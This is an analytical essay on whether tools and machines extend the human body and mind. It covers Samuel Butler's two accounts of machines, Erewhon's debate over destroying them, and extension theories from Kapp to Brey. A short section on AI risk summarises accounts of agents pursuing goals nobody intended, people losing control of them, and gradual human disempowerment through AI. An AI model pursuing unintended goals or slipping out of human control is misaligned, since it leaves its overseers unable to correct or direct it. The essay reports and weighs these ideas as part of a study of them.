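# Technology as an Extension of the Human Body, and Whether Humans Are Already Transhuman

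## The claim that tools are part of us, and what it could mean

The extension view is the idea that tools and machines extend the human body or mind. In 1865, the English writer Samuel Butler described human inventions as "extra-corporaneous limbs" in *Lucubratio Ebria*, an essay for the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Later writers applied the idea to writing, computers and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some conclude that people have always been part machine. Others add that it makes little sense to treat humans and machines as separate, even when discussing the danger AI might pose.

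A woman cycles to work on a bicycle she has owned for ten years, wearing glasses and carrying a phone in her pocket. Most people would probably say that none of these things is part of her, because she could take off the glasses, leave the phone at home and sell the bicycle, and no part of her would be missing. But she cannot read a street sign without the glasses, the phone holds numbers and appointments she never memorized, and she gives leaning the bicycle into a bend no more thought than moving her ankles.

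People who have considered such cases disagree with the first answer, though not always for the same reason. *Connections* (2009), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists its author's computer, phone, glasses and bicycle as extensions. In the 1890s the French author Louis Baudry de Saunier called the cyclist half flesh and half steel, a line that Amplitude's *Message From the Editor* quotes with approval. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), the philosopher Andy Clark, who had no implants and did not even wear glasses, wrote that he was slowly becoming "more and more a Cyborg". He was thinking of minds that spread across brains and electronic circuits, and it did not matter to him whether the circuits were implanted.

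### Five claims

Someone who says that a tool is part of us may mean any of five things. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. The means claim: tools add to what a person can do. It is true if a person with the tool can do something that the same person without it cannot do, or cannot do as well.
2. The body claim: some tools become parts of the user's body, or the brain treats them as such. It is true if a tool meets whatever standard makes a hand part of the body or, on the more modest reading, if the brain represents the tool in the way it represents a limb.
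3. The mind claim: some objects outside the skull are literally parts of a person's mind. It is true if such an object does some of the person's remembering or reasoning, and does not merely supply information to a brain that does all of it.
4. The transhuman claim: because of their tools, humans are already something more than, or other than, merely human. It is true if there is a condition of being merely human, and people have left it by using tools.
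5. The inseparability claim: because machines are extensions of humans, separating the two is meaningless when judging AI risk. It is true if no question about AI risk has an answer that depends on where the human stops and the machine starts.

Each claim is more demanding than the one before, but accepting a later claim doesn't always commit someone to the earlier ones. A diary, for instance, could be part of someone's mind without being part of her body.

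The bicycle shows that a lower claim can hold while the next one fails. A beginner who has just learned to balance already travels faster than she could walk, so the means claim holds for her. But the body claim fails if she still steers by watching the front wheel and thinking about each turn of the handlebars, as she would with any unfamiliar object. If, after ten years of practice, her brain treats the wheels much as it treats her feet, the body claim holds. The mind claim would still need something more, since an ordinary bicycle stores no memories and does no reasoning.

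A cyclist might keep all her routes on a small computer fixed to her handlebars. Even if the computer counts as part of her memory, she is transhuman only if keeping part of one's memory outside the head goes beyond being merely human, and someone could reply that humans have done this ever since they learned to write. Even if she is transhuman, some questions can be answered only by distinguishing her from the bicycle. If she runs into a parked car, for example, the insurer will ask whether she braked too late or the brake cable snapped.

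### Working definitions

A tool is any object a person uses to get something done. A machine, such as a computer running a program, is a tool with its own mechanical or electronic working parts that do some of the task. Glasses are therefore tools but not machines, while bicycles and phones are both. A New York Times column that Carder-Russell reposted in *MEDIA* (1997) instead describes machinery as "self-powered tools", which would exclude bicycles. A prosthesis is a device that makes up for a missing or impaired part of the body, such as an artificial leg or, if the term is used broadly, glasses.

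Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who worked at a state hospital in New York, introduced the word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960). They thought it dangerous to send people into space in a capsule of earthly air, and compared such a crew to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. They proposed altering the traveller instead. In a later interview that Gray quotes in *Homo Ciborg*, Clynes recalled that he had wanted a concept of people who could free themselves from their environment as far as they wished.

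The proposal built on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood pressure steady without conscious effort. Clynes and Kline wanted to add devices to that automatic control. One component already existed, a capsule that works as a tiny pump. Researchers had implanted it under the skin of rats, and it could release as little as 0.01 millilitres of a drug a day for 200 days. Adding a sensor and a controller would make the pump part of a control loop. The sensor would measure blood pressure, the controller would compare the reading with a value suited to conditions in space, and the pump would release enough of a drug to correct the difference. The loop was meant to run without the astronaut's attention. Clynes and Kline wrote that a traveller who had to keep checking and adjusting equipment to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine", whereas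 the cyborg would be free to explore and think.

A cyborg in this original sense is an organism with added components that extend its self-regulation, work below the level of consciousness, and fit it for a new environment. The woman's glasses regulate nothing, and her phone takes up her attention all day. The bicycle is a harder case, because a person riding one became Clynes's own favourite example of a cyborg, according to Michałowska (2022) in *Crossing the Border of Humanity*, a volume of conference papers. He

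chose it because a practised rider works the machine without conscious thought, so he had evidently kept the condition about consciousness and dropped the requirement for an implant. In the same volume, Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers, drops nearly all the other conditions. He counts a human plus clothes as a cyborg, and dates the first cyborgs to the first boats, more than a million years ago.

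The number of cyborgs depends almost entirely on the definition. In 1960, the only cyborgs were some rats and, if the term is stretched, a few patients with drug pumps. The column that Carder-Russell reposted mentions an estimate of about 10 percent of the population, which counts everyone with a pacemaker, an artificial limb or some other electrical or mechanical part. By Mann's definition, nearly everyone who has ever lived is a cyborg.

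The trouble extends to the whole vocabulary for combinations of people and machines. Prahl and Li (2025), in *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, collected sixty definitions of such terms and scored each for who leads (the human, the machine or both), how tightly the parts join, and whether the tone is favourable. The definitions fell into four groups that differ on all three scores. People easily confuse the first two, but how closely a device is joined to the body is separate from how much the person controls it. A pacemaker lies under the skin with wires that run into the heart, yet its wearer does not direct it from moment to moment, while a writer directs a pencil that is only held loosely in the hand.

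A cyborg, in a sense close to the original, is an organism and a device that work together as one self-regulating system, with little or no conscious effort. A transhuman is usually a human whom technology has partly changed beyond ordinary human limits, though writers define the word differently. A posthuman is a being whom technology has changed so much that it is no longer clearly human. "Transhuman" and "posthuman" are both common terms in transhumanism, a movement that Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, describes as aiming to overcome humans' present physical and mental limits with technology.

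A cyborg is not by definition transhuman or posthuman. Clynes later imagined far more drastic cyborgs than his astronaut, some with altered genes, and still maintained that such changes would not affect the essence of a human being. He thought they would change a person's capacity for emotion no more than riding a bicycle does.

### What AI risk covers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. The most serious malfunction is an AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended. This matters most for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own means, because people might lose control of them and find it difficult or impossible to regain. Experts differ widely on how likely that is, according to an account of the report by ASIS, an association of security professionals.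 Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as defrauding or blackmailing someone, breaking into a network or making a biological weapon. Systemic risks can arise even if every system works as designed and no user means harm, and the report's chapters on them cover jobs and human autonomy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could slowly lose control of their own institutions without any machine seizing power. They argue that economies and states have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without human work. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say. Pressures in one area would also add to those in the next, as companies that had replaced their workers used their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. *Why do we need social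 singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind such gradual accounts.

### From a low claim to a high one

Each kind of AI risk, as usually described, depends on distinguishing humans from machines. An unintended goal is one the system pursues but its makers did not want. Misuse involves a person using a tool for some purpose. Gradual loss of control means that humans play a shrinking part in running things as AI systems take on more. The inseparability claim would therefore change a lot if it were true, so it matters what kind of evidence people give for it. They often argue for a weaker claim and then conclude a stronger one.

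*Cyborgs-R-Us* (Levy, 2004) moves in a few pages from a claim about the body to stronger claims about the mind and human nature. Neil Levy, a philosopher, first says that people quickly take artificial limbs into their body schema, the brain's working model of the body, and that the same was true of the stick a distant ancestor picked up. He then claims that tools extend our minds "in a quite literal" sense. As evidence, he cites chimpanzees that had learned to associate physical tokens with sameness and difference. They could sort pairs of pairs, putting two matching pairs together, which chimpanzees without that training could not do. He concludes that we "have been cyborgs as long as we have been human", and infers that brain implants pose no threat to human nature.

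The chimpanzee result bears directly on the means claim, since animals trained with the tokens did something the others could not. To argue further that the tokens were part of a chimpanzee's mind, Levy relies on Clark's theory. He also stops well short of the strongest claim. He denies that implants would be a leap into a posthuman future, and he thinks the familiar worries about privacy and inequality remain as serious as before.

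Whether humans already count as cyborgs can depend on the definition. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in The Technium's *We, the Domesticated Cyborg* that if a cyborg is a being part biological and part technological, then "we humans began as cyborgs". He points to stone scrapers, which served as claws, and to cooking, which he calls an external stomach and which allowed human teeth and jaw muscles to shrink. A reader can accept these facts and still reject the conclusion under the 1960 definition, because a stone scraper does not unconsciously regulate bodily functions such as blood pressure.

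Writers on AI usually start from the claim that it extends human intelligence, but they draw quite different lessons from it. *Debate on purpose of AI*, an opinion piece in The New Times, calls machine intelligence the natural extension of human intelligence and wants readers to stop treating the two as opposites. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles takes a similar position in *The end of being human*, arguing that the separation of humanity from the artificial is an illusion. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* also describes AI as "a genuine extension of human intelligence", but infers that humans remain responsible for how they govern and use it, which presupposes that one can still say who the humans are. Some writers reject the claim that AI extends human intelligence. Steve Jobs liked to call the computer a bicycle for the mind, but Rosenberg (2026), in *AIs Are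 Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind*, argues that AI systems are outsiders that their users carry around but do not control.

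## Samuel Butler's two accounts of machines, 1863 to 1872

Two years before Butler called machines limbs, he described them in the same newspaper as a new kind of life that would rule humans. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he gave each view to an imaginary author and had a country choose between them. Both authors start from the fact that people and machines depend on each other but draw opposite conclusions.

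### Machines as successors

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he applied its theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor that he signed "Cellarius". He observed that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal or plant had changed. He proposed counting them as a new kingdom of nature, after minerals, plants and animals. People kept the machines that served them best, and he thought this shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals. He compared the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it had once been a broad, flat base that kept the hot bowl from marking the table.

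Engineers were also giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect had been for humans, until people stood to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. He thought the machines would be kind masters, because they would still need humans to feed them, mend them and build their young. He wrote that "our interests are inseparable from theirs", meaning that two races needed each other, as a shepherd and his sheep do, not that they were one creature. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against the machines. He added that anyone who replied that people could no longer do this would only prove that their servitude had begun, so no answer could count against him.

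### Machines as limbs

Butler returned to England in 1864, and from there he sent The Press an answer to his own letter, which it printed in July 1865. The title, *Lucubratio Ebria*, is Latin for something like "a drunken late-night study". It opens with a writer who takes a glass of hot whisky and water and warns that some readers will find only a drunken dream in what follows. The writer thinks it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent" who treated machines as living beings and predicted their triumph. The correspondent, of course, was Butler. The new argument goes roughly like this:

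1. Animals have no say in what limbs they get. Chance and natural selection shaped those limbs over millions of years.
2. Humans can add limbs on purpose. When an ape first carried a stick, it gained something to lean on, to hit with and eventually to use as a lever, and it learned that it could command limbs beyond those of its own body.
3. The added limbs pass from one generation to the next. Each generation keeps the useful ones and alters them, so the plough, the spade and the ship have made modern people what they are, much as their parents have.
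4. Every human society has such limbs. A race without any would, Butler thought, be wild animals and not people.
5. Inventions are therefore the main way in which the human body now develops. A machine is an addition to that body, and it is a mistake to expect it to defeat its owners.

Butler called the resulting creature a "vertebrate machinate mammal", a mammal with machinery as well as a backbone. He thought its mind had grown along with its body, because an animal that can pick things up gets to know them. Elephants probably owed their good sense to their trunks, while the bee, which has very little to handle things with, had not visibly changed for centuries. (He also thought that carrying sticks had taught our ancestors to walk upright, which is a separate claim about evolution.)

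Much of this is plausible as an account of what tools have done for people, but it would be just as plausible if Butler had written "tools" instead of "limbs". He needed a reason for the stronger word, and he offered one in *Erewhon*, a novel about an imaginary country whose people destroyed their machinery long ago. The narrator translates the treatise against machines that led them to do so, then summarizes the one serious reply, in which a defender of machines held that they were limbs.

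In *The Machines*, the last of the novel's three chapters on the subject, the defender argues that when a man digs with a spade, his right forearm becomes longer and his hand becomes a joint. He compares the handle to the knob at the end of the humerus, the bone of the upper arm. He treats the shaft as an additional bone and the oblong iron plate as a new form of hand, which can break up ground that the old hand could not.

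The comparison is better than a general remark about usefulness because it matches the parts of the spade to the parts of an arm. Someone calculating the forces involved in lifting a clod of earth would have no reason to stop at the fingertips. The defender also answers the objection that the man can put the spade down. He says that animals keep all their limbs in their own bodies, but many human limbs lie about loose, some of them hundreds of miles away. He also denies that natural limbs are special, since we use them only as machines, and a leg is just a better wooden leg than anyone can make.

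It does not follow that the spade is part of the man's body. His hand hurts if he hits it, heals if he cuts it, and has grown with him since before he was born, unlike the spade. The defender omits these differences without arguing that they are irrelevant. His remark about the wooden leg shows at most that people use their legs as they would use a device, and there may be more to having a leg than using it. So a reader can agree with every detail of the spade passage and still accept only the means claim, that tools add to what a person can do. The more modest version of the body claim, that the brain treats the spade as it treats a limb, would need evidence about brains, which Butler did not have.

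Butler's other examples stretch the word further. He describes an umbrella as an organ that a nineteenth-century Englishman grows when it rains, and says the man's watch matters more to him than a good deal of his hair. With age the man also acquires spectacles, false teeth and a wig. Butler also writes that "his memory goes in a pocket-book", which extends the claim to the mind, but he gives no argument for it. His reasoning about the spade doesn't apply here, because a notebook does not lengthen or strengthen any part of the body. To count the notebook as memory, one would have to say what memory is and show that the notebook does the same job.

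In *Erewhon*, the defender calls the railway train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once. He welcomes this as community of limbs, open to anyone who can pay the fare. A critic might object that five hundred strangers cannot share an ordinary foot, and if they can share this one, "foot" seems to mean little more than "thing that gets people from place to place".

The list ends with the equipment of a really well-developed man: a large box upon wheels, two horses and a coachman. This is a joke, but the coachman is a problem for the whole argument, because he has limbs and plans of his own and could resign. If he counts as one of his employer's limbs, then anything at someone's command is a limb, whether or not it has aims of its own. That standard puts a servant on a par with a spade, which is obviously wrong, because only the servant has wants that the employer must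 worry about.

### Rich and poor bodies

In 1865, Butler argued in The Press that if machines are limbs, people who can afford more machines have more body. He considered the rich and the poor the principal varieties of mankind, since they differed far more in "physical organisation" than the races people usually listed. A rich man could travel to England whenever he liked, while a poor man could move only within narrow limits. To Butler, anyone who could attach part of a P. and O. steamship to himself was a more highly organized being than someone who could not, and the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. He suggested measuring a man by the horse-power he could afford to set in motion, and saying that a person's organization was at a low ebb instead of calling him hard up.

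Butler compared respect for the rich to a dog's reverence for its master, but he admitted that the remark was open to question and denied that a thousand-horse man was any better than a one-horse man. The defender in *Erewhon* makes no such qualifications. He regards deference to the wealthy as the natural respect of a lower animal for a higher one. He contrasts bankers, who can speak to one another across the whole country in a second, with the poor, whose souls are clogged by matter as a fly's wings are by treacle. He also founds a custom of classifying people by horsepower.

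This still works as mockery of snobbery, but as an argument it depends on the body claim, and the facts about steamship tickets support only the means claim. Money buys abilities, and a man who loses his carriage and horses to his creditors loses several of them, but his body is unharmed. The conclusion sounds less silly if the creditors take his artificial leg. Anyone who accepts the body claim for a prosthesis must accept that, in such cases at least, being poor can mean having less of a body.

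Butler remarks that wealth divides people more than race does, but he was not an egalitarian about race. In the same essay he writes of "the lowest Australian savage", says that tribes with few implements live in a state "scarcely human at all", and claims that Chinese civilization is as fixed as that of ants and bees because the Chinese have failed to invent new limbs. These are racist judgements, and nothing in the essay marks them as part of the joke. Butler uses them as evidence that people become more fully human as their equipment improves. But his own premise that every known people has tools does not support this ranking, since it makes every people equally a race of machinate mammals. He even mentions the Australians' weapons and cooking utensils himself.

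The defender in *Erewhon* adds a worry that is not in the 1865 essay. He fears that machines might make people's powers so equal and competition so mild that people of "inferior physique" would escape notice and pass their inferiority on to their children. The whole body might eventually shrink to a useless remnant, leaving nothing of a man but soul and mechanism. Eugenicists later based policies on much the same fear about who has children, and in the novel the Erewhonians already act on it. They treat illness as a crime, discourage the sick and the ugly from breeding, and sentence a man with tuberculosis to life imprisonment with hard labour (Atmore, 2014, *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*).

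The worry also fits badly with what the defender says about wealth. He holds that machines will make people more equal, but also that they raise bankers far above everyone else. Both claims can be true only if machines reduce the differences people are born with and increase those that come from wealth.

### The case for destroying machines

The attacker's treatise begins with consciousness rather than limbs. In the opening chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, he imagines an observer of the early earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. The observer would have said that nothing conscious could ever come of it, and he would have been wrong. The attacker concludes that nobody can be sure machines will not develop some new kind of mind. He insists that he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. Supposing that conscious beings have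 existed for twenty million years, he points to what machines have done in the last thousand and asks what they might become if the world lasts another twenty million.

He then questions the boundary between living things and equipment. A hen's eggshell, he argues, is a device for holding an egg, just as an egg-cup is a device for holding the shell. The hen makes the shell inside her body and the nest outside it, for convenience, but the nest is no more of a machine than the shell. "Who can draw the line?" he asks. The defender will say much the same about a spade and an arm, but the attacker is alarmed by the lack of a line because it removes one reason to assume that a machine could never be alive.

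The attacker's main argument is that humans depend on machines. In a passage that *Samuel Butler's early technodeterminism* quotes, he imagines humanity left naked on a desert island without any machines, machine-made food or knowledge of how to build more machines. He says it would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few individuals who would soon be "worse than monkeys". He infers that even the human soul is a machine-made thing, since people think and feel as they do because of what machines have done to them. He therefore cannot ask for the destruction of every machine, as Butler had in 1863, and asks only that people get rid of as many as they can spare.

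Steam power had made the problem worse. It had increased the population, so a sudden end to steam would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. The attacker writes in *The Machines* that machines "act upon man and make him man" as much as man has acted upon and made machines. He also points to the people who already spend their working lives looking after machinery, such as stokers, colliers and the crews of coal ships. Even an engine driver, who seems free to stop his train whenever he likes, stops it only where others have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, which also keep the engine going.

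The attacker's best-known lines, about a bondage that will come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", come from a passage where he reports the views of people who don't mind the prospect. They expect machines to treat humans as well as humans treat their horses. They say most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. They also expect the change to be so gradual that it never shocks anyone's self-respect, and think the wishes of people and machines will never clash badly enough to start a fight. The attacker accepts this forecast and is horrified by it.

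This is the strongest part of the treatise, and it requires no speculation about mechanical minds, only a long series of bargains, each of which looks good to the person making it. (Present-day accounts of gradual loss of control to AI have a similar structure.) But people can depend on something without being enslaved to it. The attacker himself says that machines are almost as necessary to civilization as air is to animal life, and nobody is a slave to air. To prove bondage, he has to show that the needs of machines have begun to determine what people do. He offers stokers and colliers as examples, but they take orders from the people who own the engines and mines. Atmore notes that Butler was unusual among writers on machinery in treating it as a theological question rather than one about social relations. As a result, the treatise leaves out the owners.

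### One premise, two conclusions

A 2014 entry about the novel on the scholarly website Critical Posthumanism points out that both authors describe humans and machines as having made each other, and both assume that humans ought to be in charge. From these premises, the defender concludes that machines are no threat because they are part of us, while the attacker concludes that they are a serious threat because we can no longer do without them.

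The defender and the attacker of machines disagree about whether humans will always direct them. The defender assumes that they will, as a person directs a spade. The attacker thinks that machines will develop wants of their own or that, even if they don't, people will end up living in whatever way keeps the machines running. Both already say that humans and machines are closely entangled, so showing this does not decide between their views.

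Atmore states the defender's position more strongly than the defender does. In Atmore's reconstruction, the attacker makes a category mistake by treating machines and humanity as two things. Machines have never been separate from us, so it is "meaningless" to ask whether they might encroach on our territory. This is very close to the inseparability claim. The defender, however, worries that machines will cause the human body to degenerate. In the chapter text that Fineman (1999) posted as *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, he even works out what share particular inventions will have in the body's eventual destruction. He could hardly do that if he thought it meaningless to ask what machines might do to people.

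The Erewhonians found the attacker's argument more convincing. He had asked them to destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years, though he would have preferred five hundred. The two sides then argued for several years over a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous and set the limit at 271 years, just long enough to include it. They destroyed every invention from that period, and the civil wars that followed nearly ruined the country.

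### How much of this Butler meant

Butler liked arguing against himself. In December 1862 he published a dialogue about Darwin's theory, with one speaker for it and one against. When an article in the newspaper attacked the dialogue, he replied under the initials A.M., posing as someone with his own criticisms of it. He later sent the reply to Darwin, who answered that he had particularly enjoyed the part in which Butler criticized himself. Darwin's answer appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

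The essays on machines follow the same pattern. Butler published both views in July 1865, so he did not simply give up one for the other. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, written in 1901, he recalled enlarging the 1863 letter for a London paper, The Reasoner. The enlarged version came out on 1 July, four weeks before the essay on limbs appeared in New Zealand.

Butler rejected the takeover theory in a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the theory that machines were about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easy it is to be plausible. The novel had first appeared anonymously, and the project notes that the *Athenæum* revealed its author on 25 May 1872, two weeks after the letter. In the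 preface to the second edition, Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and presented the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he refused to name.

Butler had some reason to play the chapters down, since he admired Darwin and reviewers were reading them as an attack on Darwin. But the chapters support his account of them. The attacker relies freely on evolution, then says he would lose all self-respect if even one of his remote ancestors had not been human. He credits a potato in a dark cellar with "low cunning" because it grows towards the light. Atmore, who sorts the attack into eight arguments and counts the reply as a ninth, thinks the potato is meant to make the reasoning look ridiculous. He also finds that some of the eight contradict each other. For example, the attacker says that an engine can refuse to work, much as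 a person with free will can, but also that free will is an illusion.

Atmore's main concern is how easily analogies mislead, and this applies to the defender of machines as much as to the attacker. A steam engine is like an animal in some respects, as a spade is like a forearm, but each author concludes from a real likeness that the two are the same kind of thing.

Scholars still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to criticize him, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines. It also quotes the novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler's way of "muddling up the actual and the impossible". The same history assumes that the machine chapters represent Butler's own thinking, because they grew out of his earlier essays. The letter to Darwin makes that hard to believe, at least for the takeover theory.

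Butler said later that he had believed more in the view of machines as limbs than in the theory that they would take over. He gave the limb view only a couple of pages in *Erewhon* because he had lost his copy of the essay on it and because the other view was more amusing. The length of the attack on machines in the book, and its victory there, are therefore weak evidence of his sympathies. In the 1901 preface he wrote that the limb view had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still thought "quite sound". On the way to that theory, he reversed the comparison and asked what would follow if our natural limbs were machines that we had made for ourselves, and we had forgotten how.

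## What "extension" means in theories of technology

In 1877, the year Butler's *Life and Habit* appeared, the German schoolteacher Ernst Kapp published *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Elements of a Philosophy of Technology"), the first book to present itself as a philosophy of technology. Butler had asked what would follow if limbs were machines, whereas Kapp proposed, as a serious theory of all tools, that machines are copies of limbs.

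Later theorists kept the idea that tools extend people but disagreed about what they extend. Lawson (2017), in *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, defines an extension theory as any view that artefacts extend the human organism by replicating, amplifying or supplementing what the body or mind can do. This definition allows at least four theses about what a tool extends: the form of an organ, the function of an organ, a person's intentions, or the set of means a person has for getting things done. The philosopher Philip Brey examined the first three and proposed the fourth in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (2000), and most of the counterexamples below are his.

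### The form of organs

Kapp called his theory organ projection. He held that people unconsciously transfer the form, workings and proportions of their bodies to the things they make, and notice the likeness only afterwards. A forearm with a clenched fist is a natural hammer. In the simplest artificial hammer, a wooden handle lengthens the arm and a stone replaces the fist. In the same way, the stiff index finger with its sharp nail became the drill, a row of teeth became the saw, the bent finger became a hook and the hollow hand a bowl. Kapp saw molars in every mill, whether wind, water or steam turned the stone. He thought the telegraph matched the nerves so closely that one could call its cables the nerves of humanity without adding "so to speak".

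He expected such likenesses because a tool is meant to increase the power of some organ, and he thought that only that organ could supply the tool's proper form. He also argued from language, since the Greek word *organon* first meant a part of the body and then a tool, and the philologist Lazarus Geiger had traced the names of tools back to words for bodily activities.

Neither argument is convincing. A job limits the shape a tool can have but usually leaves several possibilities. Nails and glue, for example, can both hold two boards together. And a word for scraping could pass from fingernails to a sharp stone because both scrape, even if they looked nothing alike.

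In his last chapter, Kapp writes that he has found artefacts "without exception" to be copies of parts of the organism, so a single clear exception would refute him. Brey offers fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as exceptions. A defender could compare a net to webbed fingers, but anything resembles anything else in some respect. Kapp's claim that the copying is unconscious also makes the theory harder to test, because an inventor who says she never thought of a hand has not contradicted him. Hölting, Lehmann and colleagues add that if all invention were unconscious copying, nobody could discover something new by deliberate research.

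This criticism does not apply to all of Kapp's book. He was less interested in the history of tools than in what people learn about themselves from tools, and he pointed out that anatomists had named many parts of the body after objects outside it. People may well use machines to understand their bodies, even if they did not model those machines on the body.

Kapp treated the body as the model for everything because he thought highly of it. He called the human being the "ideal animal", the peak of organic development on earth. In their introduction to a modern edition, Maye and Scholz (2015) distinguish him from Sigmund Freud and Arnold Gehlen, later writers who thought of tools as compensation for a deficient body. Freud described man as a weak animal who had turned himself into a "prosthetic god", though his auxiliary organs had not grown onto him and still gave him trouble. Gehlen thought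 humans were so poorly equipped by nature that they could survive only by artificial means. He sorted tools by whether they strengthen an organ, replace it or relieve it of work. Torres (2010), in *(Post)Human-Technology Relations*, illustrates these categories with the microscope, the spear and the wheel, and then refines the list. An artificial leg that works exactly as well as a natural one is a substitute but not an enhancement, whereas a bicycle enhances its rider's mobility without replacing any part of her body.

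These two views of the body give different reasons for calling a tool an organ, but neither shows that the tool is part of its user. Freud called tools organs and still thought they were poorly attached. According to a review by William Stewart, quoted in *Organ projection*, Kapp held that one cannot cleanly distinguish a prosthesis from the human body. If his reason was that people model prostheses on bodies, it is a weak one, because a portrait is modelled on a face without being part of it.

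### The functions of organs

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan dropped the requirement about form. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he described all technologies as "extensions of our physical and nervous system to increase power and speed". Brey reconstructs his thesis as the claim that every artefact does something a human organ already does, and adds to that function, amplifies it or takes it over.

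This deals with most of Kapp's difficulties. A telephone looks nothing like an ear, but it lets people hear from farther away, and a net catches things, as hands do. McLuhan treated clothing as an extension of the skin because it keeps in heat, and the wheel as feet in rotation. He thought that electric media had taken over the storage and handling of information from the nervous system, so that a human being "now wears its brain outside its skull". He expected computers to extend consciousness as well, by automating creative thought. (He also believed that extending an organ numbs it, and even called this self-amputation.)

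Electric light is a counterexample, since no human organ gives off even a modest amount of light. McLuhan's defenders could answer that a lamp extends the eye because it lets people see at night, but a lamp does not see. It supplies something the eye needs in order to work, as food does. Explosives, electromagnets and roads raise similar problems. We can always find a description vague enough to cover both an artefact and an organ, such as that hands and ionizers both "transform matter", but we learn almost nothing about either from such a comparison.

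McLuhan's remark about power and speed fails for a separate reason. Brey notes that people design many artefacts to spare themselves work they could do well, and such artefacts need not do it better or faster. A dishwasher may take two hours to clean plates that its owner could wash in ten minutes.

Koltun and Burke, in *The Extended Body Extended*, point out that the body in McLuhan's account is imagined. A door knob is designed for a hand of a certain size and strength, and a car's ceiling for a person of a certain height. Someone with severe arthritis may find the same knob useless, in which case it doesn't extend her hand. Whether a tool adds to a function therefore depends on who uses it, which is awkward for a theory about the hand or the eye in general.

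### Intentions and means

David Rothenberg, in *Hand's End* (1993), also compares tools to human faculties, but he thinks they primarily extend human intention. When we make something, he writes, "we thrust our intentions upon the world". Suppose a gardener builds a fence to keep rabbits away from her lettuces. Her intention normally guides only her own movements, but the fence keeps the rabbits out even while she sleeps. If Rothenberg is right, every artefact extends someone's intention beyond their body in this way.

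Rothenberg thinks that tools change people's aims and give them new ones, as well as carrying out what people already wanted. Someone who buys a car to shorten her journey to work may later move twice as far away because she has the car, though neither she nor the manufacturer had intended this. He also holds that technology can extend only those faculties that people understand mechanically, which leaves out judgement, morality and what he calls the sense of place. Here he disagrees with McLuhan, who expected machines to take over the highest kinds of thinking.

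Brey doubts that intentions can be extended. A gardener who builds a fence to protect her lettuces gains another way of getting what she wants, but her wish to protect them is no larger than before, and it is not in the fence. Brey also points out that a theory of extended intentions would be a theory of the human will, whereas the aim was to explain technology.

He therefore replaces intentions with means. His Extension Thesis is that all artefacts extend the set of naturally given means by which people realize their intentions. The natural means are the faculties a person can deliberately use: limbs, voluntary muscles, senses, and whatever thinking is under conscious control, but not digestion or reflexes. External means lie outside this standard set, and a person can lose them or give them away. Brey's example is someone standing under a tree she cannot climb, with an apple ten feet above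 her. She cannot get the apple with her body alone, but she can with a long stick, a ladder or a chainsaw.

Brey avoids the counterexamples because no tool in this example has to resemble an arm. An electric lamp adds to what people can do whether or not their bodies can produce light. Explosives, nets and telephones also add to what people can do. Brey extends the thesis to objects that work only because people agree on what they mean, such as banknotes and wedding rings. A ring's physical properties don't show that its wearer is married, but people can still use it to show this.

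Brey says that the thesis has no counterexamples, which is nearly right. A quack remedy adds to the seller's powers but not the patient's, and a failed perpetual-motion machine adds nothing to what its inventor can do. Exceptions are hard to find among artefacts that work.

But the thesis is secure because it claims so little. Kapp and McLuhan each tied a tool to a particular organ, so if they had been right, a telephone would have some special connection to an ear. Brey ties a tool only to a person's purposes, so his thesis is the means claim with a more careful account of what counts as a means.

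### How a tool relates to an organ

Brey still compares tools with organs, but only to classify the tools. A tool is an amplifying extension if a human organ already performs its function, and a complementary extension if, like a magnet, it adds a function that no organ has.

An amplifying tool can replace, supplement or enhance an organ. A car replaces the legs, because the driver no longer uses them to cover the distance. Clothes supplement the skin, since both keep the body warm. A telescope enhances the eye by forming a unit with it, in which seeing begins when light reaches the telescope's front lens. An infrared detector, by contrast, works without the eye. A megaphone and a speech synthesizer differ in the same way, because only the megaphone needs a voice.

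Brey also distinguishes tools by how people experience them. People perceive or act through an embodied tool and largely stop noticing it. Brey takes this idea from the philosopher Don Ihde and traces it back to Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The standard example is a blind man's cane. Once he has learned to use it, he attends to the kerb at its tip rather than the handle in his palm. A roof remains separate from the person under it, who does not perceive or act through it. A tool can be embodied without amplifying an existing ability. Brey's examples are saws and pianos, because bare hands have no ability to saw or play the piano that these tools could increase.

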